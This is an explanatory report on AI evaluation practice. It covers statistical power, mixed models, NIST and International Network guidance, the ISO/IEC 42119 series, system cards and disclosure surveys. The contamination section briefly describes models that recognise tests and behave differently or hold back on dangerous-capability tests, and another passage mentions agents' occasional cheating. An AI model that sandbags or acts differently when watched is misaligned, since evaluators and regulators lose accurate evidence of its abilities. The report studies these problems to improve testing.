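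If each model answered 1,000 questions and the percentages stayed the same, the intervals would shrink to about 80.5–85.2% and 84.8–88.9%. They would still overlap, but the gap would be 2.5 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time.

An evaluator can also work backwards to plan a test. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of questions per model is about

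n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' true success rates. For 83% and 87%, that gives roughly 1,250 questions per model. The gap enters as a square, so detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many questions. The security benchmarks in the third joint exercise had 40 and 79.

Testing both models on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Some questions are hard for every model, and a paired comparison removes that source of noise, because only the questions on which the models differ help to show which is better. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both models get 81 right and 11 wrong, only the stronger one solves six, and only the weaker one solves two. The scores are again 83 and 87, but the bracket in the formula becomes the share of questions on which the models differ, 0.08, minus the square of the gap.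 If the pattern held in a longer test, about 385 shared questions would be enough. Pairing reduces the number more when the models tend to fail on the same questions. If their failures were unrelated, the evaluator would again need about 1,250.

### These questions, or questions like them

The calculations so far treat the 100 questions as a sample from a larger set, but sometimes an evaluator cares only about those 100 questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark.

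If each model in the example always gives the same answer to a given question, their benchmark accuracies are exactly 83% and 87%, with no uncertainty. The second model is better on those 100 questions, but it may not be better on new questions of the same kind, and the wide intervals above reflect that uncertainty. Generalized accuracy scores are uncertain because of both sources of variance described for the third joint exercise, differences between questions and differences between attempts at the same question. Only differences between attempts make benchmark accuracy uncertain.

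Evaluators usually average the scores and calculate the standard error by dividing the scores' standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, explains that the resulting confidence interval is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The interval is valid for generalized accuracy, but evaluators could narrow it by running each question several times.

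Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method called a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which is well established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that a given AI model answers a given question correctly, a is the AI model's ability, and d is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number that can take any value. The word "mixed" refers to the different treatment of the two terms. The analyst estimates a fixed ability for each AI model but treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve, and estimates the width of that curve from the data.

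An AI model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty (d = 0), a 50% chance when d is 2, and a 12% chance when d is 4. Its generalized accuracy is the average of p over the bell curve of question difficulty. If the curve has a standard deviation of 2, that average is about 77%. It is lower than 88% because an unusually hard question lowers the model's chance of success by more than an equally unusual easy one raises it.

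The assumption that question difficulty follows a bell curve allows conclusions about questions that nobody has written yet. It would be a poor fit for a benchmark with one cluster of trivial questions and another of nearly impossible ones. NIST acknowledges that GLMMs depend on more assumptions than simple averages do, but notes that evaluators can check some of them and that the checks can expose problems in a benchmark's design.

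Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as averaging did, with narrower intervals. The results also showed that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer can therefore have little reason to expect better answers to new questions from the higher-ranked model, even when the leaderboard ranking is correct.

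Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned. Either people and models find different questions hard, or some of the labels were wrong.

Other researchers have begun to use the same method. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared language models on yes/no questions about 200 papers, with a random term for each paper because some papers are harder to read than others. It found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but this does not show that the models were equally good. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran each prompt under several conditions and used a random term for each prompt to avoid counting repeated answers as independent evidence. Some statisticians think the field should have adopted such methods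 sooner. The speaker in *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk on comparing language models, called a 2024 Anthropic paper on simpler standard errors correct but "very myopic", given that generalized linear models had existed for 51 years.

### Reliability and discrimination

In NIST's analysis of BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments were logically valid. The average scores don't show that the models tended to get the same table questions right or wrong on each attempt, while their answers to a single argument question varied more.

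In their criticism of the 800-2 draft, Princeton University researchers argue that benchmark evaluations concentrate on whether an agent can do a task and neglect whether it does so dependably. Two agents may each succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails at the same tasks, its users can avoid giving it those tasks. If the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, and its attempts are independent, it will complete a given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time.

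The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. They measured consistency, robustness to changed conditions, safety, and predictability (whether an agent can tell when it is likely to fail). Agents often handled real technical faults well, such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was merely reworded. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers describe these findings as preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. The models also predate the current generation, so the results are a good reason to measure reliability but don't show how reliable agents are now.

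Measuring predictability well would require cleaner benchmarks. The researchers found that errors in the answer key of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, badly distorted their predictability scores. An agent that solved a task and was rightly confident looked overconfident when the key marked it wrong. After the researchers removed tasks with known errors, almost every agent's score improved.

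They asked NIST to make reliability a fifth principle of test design and to treat several runs per task as a basic requirement. NIST's draft discusses the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Network's July guide also recommends several runs, but to reduce uncertainty in the score rather than to report inconsistency as a finding.

Civil rights groups' objections concerned the first stage of the process, when evaluators choose what to measure. The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations signed the alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The alliance had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether several language models steered homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions come in that first stage. A tester could follow every later step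 with a benchmark on housing law and never learn that a model sends Black and white buyers with the same budget to different neighbourhoods.

The groups want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to look for disparate treatment, where a model gives different answers to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and for disparate impact, where a protected group does worse overall. They also want separate results for each demographic group and benchmarks written for each field. Some of their requests use the word "require", but voluntary guidance can't require anything.

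NFHA's experience is also relevant to the Network's rule about scoring. Manual checks of the raw data found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The alliance also identified a risk that the judge model's provider would withdraw it, which would break the evaluation. A tester who then switched to a new judge could compare new scores with earlier ones only if the new judge regraded the old answers.

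The groups also asked for monitoring after a system's release. NIST (2026) published a report on that subject in March, NIST AI 800-4. It collects gaps, barriers and open questions from the field, including repeated calls for more guidance on methods, so it doesn't yet give deployers a method for monitoring.

### What the guidance leaves out

NAAIMES's July guide does not cover red-teaming, in which testers try to break through a system's safeguards, or human uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves a person's performance compared with, for example, an internet search. It leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and most issues specific to testing agents. It also does not explain how to write a new evaluation or interpret the results.

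These exclusions matter for the regulator in the earlier example, who had to judge model M by its refusals. The Network's guide leaves out tests of refusals, even automated ones, so it would help the regulator find out whether M can explain how to make a nerve agent, but not how often M would agree to do so.

Other documents fill some of the gaps. NIST's 800-2 draft covers agents to some extent, and the Network refers readers to it and to several research papers. According to UK AISI, the Network will next work on further best practices, particularly for agents. Singapore's institute has published advice on testing whole systems. It covers building realistic test environments and judging both the result and how the system reached it.

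NIST addressed uplift on 24 November 2026 in a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the US government now uses in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). NIST's centre has changed its initials from CAISI to CAISSI.

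In August 2026 NIST also published a broader draft. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method organisations can use to design their own assessments of almost any kind of AI system. Corporate Compliance Insights lists the method's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. A bank may learn more from an assessment it designs around its own aims than from a public benchmark, but a foreign regulator will find that assessment harder to compare with those of other organisations.

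### Contamination and models that recognise a test

A laboratory can follow all this guidance and still report a misleading score. One cause is contamination, which means that the model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Suppose a model can solve 75% of new questions of a certain kind, but 30 of a benchmark's 100 questions were in its training data and it answers all 30 correctly. It will also solve about 53 of the other 70, for a score of about 83%.

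Nothing in the protocol would reveal the problem. A second laboratory using the same questions would also get about 83%, so the result would be reproducible. The confidence interval would not reveal it either, because it accounts for chance in the choice of questions and assumes that the model has not seen any of them before.

The usual defence is to keep the questions or answers private, which NIST now offers as a service. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers can volunteer models for tests on blind data in a closed environment, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. But private questions make another part of the guidance harder to follow, because outsiders can't read them to check whether they measure what the tester claims.

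A model may also behave differently when something in a prompt suggests it is being tested. NAAIMES treats this as a threat to external validity, since such cues are unlikely to appear in real use. It makes good behaviour in a test less convincing. It can also distort tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that holds back may score too low even with careful elicitation.

The Network asks evaluators to report any case in which a model writes that it may be in a test, and to discuss how this could affect the results. But a model may still detect a test without writing so, and the Network describes measuring this unspoken awareness as an open research problem. Keeping the questions private does not prevent detection, because a model can recognise a test without having seen its questions before.

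## Draft standards, blind tests and the ISO/IEC series on AI testing

The guidance for evaluators from NIST and the International Network is the advice of a small group of government bodies. Such advice becomes an international standard only when national standards bodies agree on a text in an ISO/IEC committee. The committee for AI is SC 42, which is now writing a series on AI testing called ISO/IEC 42119.

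### From proposal to publication

The current ISO/IEC rulebook (2026) divides the development of a standard into seven stages: preliminary, proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry, approval and publication. Committee members first have three months to vote on whether to take up a proposal. The proposal needs a simple majority of participating members, at least five of which must actively support the project and nominate experts. A working group then writes drafts until it has one for the whole committee to comment on. At the enquiry stage, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote, according to ISO's *Stage codes*. According to an older ISO planning chart, two-thirds of the committee's participating members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative.

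The process does not require unanimity. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) agreed to hold a ballot on a framework for describing machine learning models, with a Chinese editor, although Britain and the United States objected and seven other countries abstained.

ISO's chart allowed two years for an accelerated project and three for an ordinary one. Stricter rules took effect on 5 October 2026. According to ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a commentary by a long-standing member of the ISO/IEC committee on information security, a preliminary project now has 24 months to finish. A full standard has 36 months, or 48 with an extension, and faces cancellation if it misses the deadline. An idea that goes through both stages, with the extension, could therefore still spend six years in committee. The commentator also warns that a country that dislikes a standard could now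 try to stop it by stalling until the deadline passes.

These deadlines do not cover Technical Specifications, which ISO uses for subjects still under technical development. All four parts of ISO/IEC 42119 described below are Technical Specifications.

### What the 42119 series covers

| Part | Subject | Project began | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | February 2022 | Published November 2025 |
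| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | November 2022 | Second final draft (August 2026) |
| 7 | Red teaming | April 2025 | Early drafting (August 2026) |
| 8 | Generative AI systems that take and return text | September 2025 | Early drafting (June 2026) |

SC 42 shares the work with SC 7, the software engineering committee. Part 2 is a 34-page guide to applying SC 7's existing software-testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI (ISO/IEC, 2025). Testers choose tests based on the risks of the particular system.

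South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) led the work on Part 2. Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* reports that Part 2 adds two stages to ordinary software testing, one for data quality and one for the model. It also covers tests for bias, for errors caused by changed inputs, and for drift, a decline in performance once the system is in operation. The newspaper expects accredited laboratories to use the standard. They would still need to get pass marks elsewhere, since ISO/IEC's summary mentions only choosing and using tests.

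Part 3 covers formal methods (mathematical proofs that software meets its specification), simulation and evaluation. ISO/IEC sent its final draft back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), although MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wrote in late 2025 that Parts 2 and 3 had advanced to the publication stage. ISO/IEC registered a second final draft of Part 3 on 6 February 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) still listed it as a draft in August.

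ETRI also edits Part 7, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. ISO/IEC intends this part to explain how to plan, carry out and report red-teaming of any kind of AI system. The Network's July guide does not cover red-teaming.

Singapore proposed Part 8. In the proposal, ISO/IEC describes current methods of assessing generative AI as fragmented and says that industry, including model developers, increasingly wants common ones. Part 8 would cover benchmarks and red-teaming and explain the strengths and limits of each, but it would not cover attacks such as data poisoning, where someone tampers with the training data. The proposal cites the first two joint exercises by government institutes as examples of combining several approaches.

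Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls Part 8 the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. Part 8 was still a draft when SC 42 met in Singapore that April, with more than 250 experts expected. In June, ISO/IEC listed it as an approved project with a draft prepared by a working group.

MLCommons is helping to write Part 8, including its guidance on what makes a benchmark useful. It has relevant experience, but it also publishes its own benchmarks, and Parts 2 and 3 cite some of them as examples. Other members of the working group therefore have good reason to check that the guidance does not simply describe MLCommons's existing benchmarks.

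### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to shorten the process by giving committees a nearly finished text, called a "zero draft", at the start. It announced this pilot project in March 2025 after hearing complaints that AI standards take too long and that the people who write them represent too narrow a range of expertise. Anyone can comment on a zero draft without joining a standards committee. NIST publishes an outline and then a full draft, revises the draft after further comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal.

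One of the pilot's two subjects is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* (2025) defines each term separately. Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any documented, methodical way of finding out how far something meets a set of criteria, including interviews and surveys. Testing is a method of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. A hospital chatbot could pass verification because it answers in under two seconds, as the contract requires, but fail validation because nurses also need it to read handwritten charts, which the contract doesn't require.

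The planned standard has five clauses. The first three set out its scope, references and terms. The fourth explains the concepts and their limits, and the fifth covers what an organisation needs before it evaluates anything, such as clear objectives, a budget and independent assessors. One appendix would give worked examples and another a catalogue of methods, which NIST admits will be incomplete.

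NIST considers formal verification of large models generally out of reach, expects many findings to be probabilistic, and doubts that any method will fully settle some disputed questions about ethical behaviour. It also warns that a security test of the model alone misses the infrastructure around it. Reports should therefore explain what the evaluators could not measure, why they made their main choices, how uncertain the results are, and how the results may change over time.

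Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025) dates the outline to 29 July 2025. NIST planned to use comments received by 12 September in the first full draft. A year after the outline, NIST's project page still had no full TEVV draft. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the first zero draft to appear covered the pilot's other subject, public documentation of models and datasets. NIST released it in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September.

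A finished TEVV draft would still have to go through several votes. NIST plans to give it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose the draft to SC 42, which would have to accept it. After that, NIST expects to have no more influence over the text than an ordinary contributor.

The history of Part 2 suggests that NIST has picked the right stage to shorten. ISO/IEC registered the project on 21 February 2022 and started the ballot on a committee draft 34 months later, on 23 December 2024. The remaining steps to publication took little more than ten months. A good zero draft could replace much of the early drafting, but the months NIST spends on its own drafts also count. With TEVV, NIST has so far moved the drafting out of the committee without showing that it can draft faster.

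### Custom assessments and blind tests

Two other NIST projects of 2026 do not depend on an ISO/IEC vote. One is the TEVV-Athlon framework, a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment, which NIST published as draft NIST AI 200-2 on 7 August, with comments open until 6 October. As in a decathlon, the assessment combines several events. NIST calls the means of testing a system "Events" and "Tools". They produce data on "Blocks", each of which is tied to a concept the organisation wants to measure. A hospital might have nurses question a chatbot about real cases in one event and testers try to extract patient records in another, then use the data to judge accuracy and privacy separately.

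The draft includes a worked example and covers systems from simple statistical models to agents. The American standards institute ANSI contrasts the draft with "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The other project, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), gives every model the same test. NIST (2026) set out the plan on 24 July. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules can enter as a model provider or a data provider. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival as capacity allows. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it, and in return learn how well leading models perform that task. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests and how useful the tests are likely to be.

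The first three tests use data on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* adds that NIST will begin with models that process both images and text. A public leaderboard will list each model, dataset, task, metric and score, with a measure of uncertainty. NIST wants to expand the programme to hundreds of tests over four phases, but launched it with results from only one model.

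Hidden test data makes scores more comparable because contamination does not affect all models equally. A model that saw some of a public test's questions in training can outscore an equally able model that did not, but the two should score about the same on questions that neither has seen.

The programme's results are comparable partly because NIST runs every test with the same metrics and scoring. Secret questions alone would not have prevented the gap between laboratories' GSM8K scores in the institutes' pilot, which arose because their software read the answers differently.

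A developer can tune a model to a blind test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions and announcing only the best score. The scores are also weak evidence of how a model will perform on other kinds of work. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* caution readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, and state that a published result is not a government endorsement. The first three tests would not show a regulator whether a chatbot refuses to help with crime.

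### Do formal standards come too late?

Critics often object that formal standards describe methods testers have already abandoned. Lane writes more mildly that AI standards will often lag behind the deployment of a technology, especially in generative AI. This delay is more serious when a law relies on the standards, as the EU's AI Act does with European harmonised standards.

The dates of the 42119 series support the objection. Work on Part 2 began nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ISO/IEC published it three years after that release. The working group could update its text in the meantime, but according to the proposal for Part 8, Part 2 lacks specific guidance for generative systems that answer text prompts. ISO/IEC closed the vote on that proposal on 10 June 2025, so the committee knew about the gap almost five months before Part 2 came out.

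Part 8 may also arrive late. The project began on 12 September 2025, two months after government institutes published the first results of their joint agent tests. It covers systems that take text and return text, while agents also send emails, run programs and move money. If Part 8 takes as long as Part 2 did, ISO/IEC will publish it around May 2029.

A common argument is that rules about process and reporting become outdated more slowly than the tests themselves. Part 8 is intended to follow this approach by stating what an assessment should achieve and cover, without setting numbers such as a minimum count of prompts. NIST keeps specific methods out of the main text of its TEVV standard because it thinks the field is changing too fast to standardise them.

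The joint exercises partly support this reply. A 2024 standard requiring GSM8K would have committed laboratories to a test on which good models already scored close to the maximum. A rule requiring laboratories to report their prompts, token limits and method of reading answers would have helped explain the gap between the Singaporean and American scores, and would be just as useful for testing an agent today.

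But reporting rules go out of date too. A rule written for question-and-answer tests might not cover simulated users, such as those that invented task details when Korea and Singapore tested agents.

General rules also do less to make results agree. Enterprise Singapore wants Part 8 to improve reproducibility and comparability. But Korea's and Singapore's headline scores for the best model differed almost fivefold, even though the two had agreed on the scenarios and the conditions for success. A standard that required each laboratory to describe its scaffold would help readers understand such a gap. To close it, the laboratories would have to use much more similar software and settings, which are the details that go out of date fastest.

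Companies have their own reasons to prefer general rules. TechNet (2025), a network of technology chief executives, praised NIST for offering a framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". Developers need some freedom to fit tests to their products, but it also lets them choose tests they expect to do well on.

A standard could limit that freedom without fixing the test content. It could require laboratories to use questions that the model has not seen, replace them regularly and publish the settings. An independent body could choose the questions and change them without an international vote. AITE is one example of how such a body might work, but its first tests cover different kinds of tasks from the chatbot tasks in Part 8.

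## Reporting evaluation results so that developers can be compared

A reporting standard helps only if developers apply it to the documents that people read. For a frontier model, the main one is the system card (also called a model card or model report), which developers usually publish when they release the model. A system card describes the model, gives its benchmark scores, and reports tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It also gives the developer's conclusions about the model's risks.

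Developers largely decide which tests to report and how much to explain about each. Laws in the EU and some American states now require some disclosure, but no common format is widely used. Two model cards seldom allow a fair comparison, even when both give a score for the same test.

### One virology test in three system cards

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, created the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. In spring 2025, three developers reported results from versions of the test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the three accounts.

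| | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the test | Early question set, pick one answer | Pick every correct answer | Early question set, pick one answer |
| Labelled confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Score of human experts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |

These cards were among the most detailed of their time. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the developers may now report the test differently.

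The biggest difference is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind used a test format in which the model picks one correct answer, while Anthropic used a harder one in which it must pick every correct answer. If a question has four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time in the first format but only about 7% of the time in the second, because there are 15 possible combinations of answers.

The easier format may have hidden an improvement. In OpenAI's card, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested them in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format could no longer distinguish between the models, although the early version also had slightly different questions. OpenAI did disclose which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. But readers of the card could not tell how much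 the format affected the scores.

In its model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how close it was to an expert. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the card's six chemical and biological tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison needs care because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

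None of the developers described their elicitation fully. If two of the cards had reported scores ten points apart, a reader could not have told how much of the gap came from the models and how much from the prompts, tools or number of attempts.

### What a full report would contain

Reed and colleagues scored the cards against STREAM, a voluntary standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and how the results were interpreted. Some criteria cover simple facts, such as the number of questions and the exact version of the model. Under others, a developer should state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how much time it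 allowed for interpreting the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant.

Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Of these 23, 16 were each met at least partly by at least one developer on some test, but no developer met nearly that many on a single test. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or partly, on one test and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

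The developers wrote these cards before STREAM existed, so the scores show how they reported by default. The comparison's three authors had also helped to write STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by having two people score most tests independently and by inviting the companies to object.

STREAM covers one type of test in one field, but the Canadian AI Safety Institute has published a shorter list that applies to any evaluation. At a minimum, evaluators should state the test's purpose and the uses its results apply to, the method, the exact model or system and its settings, the limits of the results (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflict of interest. The institute's advice on method includes details that caused trouble in the joint exercises, such as the prompt and version of a judge model, the instructions to human graders, and how far people checked automated scores. The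 institute wants fuller disclosure for riskier systems.

The Canadian institute also refers evaluators to a report template from CAISI and expects such templates to become more common. For tests of agents, NIST's centre encourages evaluators to report how they reviewed the transcripts, because spot checks can miss occasional cheating.

Disclosure of conflicts of interest is among the weakest parts of current reporting. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format with six headings to put a test in context: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. The integrity heading covers how the auditors were selected and paid. The auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

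Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. They gave each report 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for comprehensive information on each of these nine components. The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest on access (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

Only three of the 20 reports scored above zero for integrity, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports by outside evaluators, including the British institute and the research groups METR and Apollo Research, scored zero. Regulators value outside tests largely because they expect the testers to be independent, but these reports contained no information on how the testers were chosen or paid.

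A common format for system cards may eventually come through ISO/IEC. NIST's zero draft on documentation, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), contains templates for describing datasets and models, and others could check a developer's documents against them. But the draft defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, leaving out the filters often used with it. NIST considers documentation of whole systems less mature and has left it for later. A developer could therefore follow the model template without describing the filter that blocks most harmful requests, even though a hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know about it.

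### Scores as data

Even good reports are hard to compare in large numbers if each is a PDF with its own layout. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a shared data format and a public database, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026. Each record lists who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores. An optional file holds the individual questions and answers.

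The format also records what each metric means, because a shared name can hide different calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(L/N)

where L is the model's total prediction error on a text and N is the length of the text. Some software measures length in tokens and some in words. On one standard text, Llama 2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second, although its predictions are identical.

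Scores can also differ when the metric is the same. Testers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they used different evaluation software. The database keeps both results and shows the discrepancy.

Batzner and colleagues kept the list of required fields short so that contributors could add older and incomplete results, but many records therefore have gaps. On average across 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature setting and 27% include the name of the service that ran the model. The largest sources omit the service name more often, so 98% of all results in the database lack it.

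*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that draws on this database and flags what is missing from each result. Its reproducibility test requires only the temperature and maximum answer length and, for agents, the test software, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Even so, 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one of these. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model on the same benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

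These figures may make developers look more secretive than they are. The records come from converted log files, leaderboards and volunteers, so a setting a developer mentions only in the text of a system card may count as missing. But someone comparing thousands of results can't easily use a setting that appears only deep in a PDF.

Readers also can rarely check one result against another, because 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In 94 (52%) of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be noise. Results reported only by the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

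### Surveys of companies' disclosure

Other surveys examine companies rather than individual scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much it disclosed on topics from training data to its models' effects on society. The team asked companies to submit reports, gathered the information itself for six of them, and discussed its findings with the companies.

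The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 average can't be compared directly with earlier ones because the team had revised the indicators and added companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all scored between 2 and 37 points lower than in 2024, but they were also scored on the new indicators. Stronger evidence of a decline comes from cases where a company stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

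Wan and colleagues found that companies generally ran many evaluations on their main models but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to judge the risk of contamination. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the survey all scored in the middle. The researchers think large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one.

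A system card's conclusions also depend on the developer's safety framework, a policy that sets out which test results would lead the company to add safeguards or pause. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 of these policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

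All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on subjective words such as "severe". Two developers could therefore get the same score on the same test, with identical settings, and reach opposite conclusions without breaking their own policies. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the industry.

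Stelling and colleagues borrowed their criteria from industries with decades of practice, so they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also rated written commitments rather than conduct, so a careful company with a vague policy would score poorly.

### What evaluators have reason to withhold

The Canadian institute recommends selective disclosure, in which evaluators withhold dangerous content, attack methods and test items that could leak into training data. A test of chemical weapons knowledge may contain detailed correct answers, and a full account of a successful jailbreak (a method of getting past a model's safeguards) also shows readers how to repeat it.

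The institute's solution is layered disclosure. The public should get enough information to understand a result, without the dangerous details. For a secret dataset, that means explaining how the evaluators built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. Governments, evaluation networks and other trusted bodies can see more, under suitable controls. Developers may need the detailed findings, including vulnerabilities, to fix their models.

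Contamination needs a different approach, because the questions may be harmless. The institute proposes that evaluators publish only part of a dataset and use the rest as a control. If a model scores 90% on the published questions and 72% on equally hard unpublished ones, it has probably trained on the published set or similar material. Evaluators would have to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training material.

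Under STREAM, a developer that omits a sensitive detail from its public system card can show it to a trusted independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the card. This could help a foreign regulator, but only if the regulator trusts the body and the statement makes clear what the body examined. A country with no institute among these bodies would have to rely on the public card and on other countries' assurances.

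The need for secrecy poorly explains many of the gaps in the virology results, because publishing confidence intervals and human experts' scores would not help anyone make a virus. The case is less clear for elicitation, since a prompt that brings out a model's best performance might also help an attacker.

Developers can often disclose something useful about a private test. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. The card gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required factual knowledge or planning. Reed and colleagues argue that readers would have learned a good deal from a single example, redacted if necessary, and that the test would have kept most of the benefits of being private. OpenAI had already published a redacted example of this sort.

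### Box-ticking and training to the test

The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation. The simplest form of gaming is to fill in every field without improving the test. McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluations. In the Audit Cards survey, a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. This disclosure helps readers, but a regulator would be wrong to treat a high reporting score as evidence that a model is safe.

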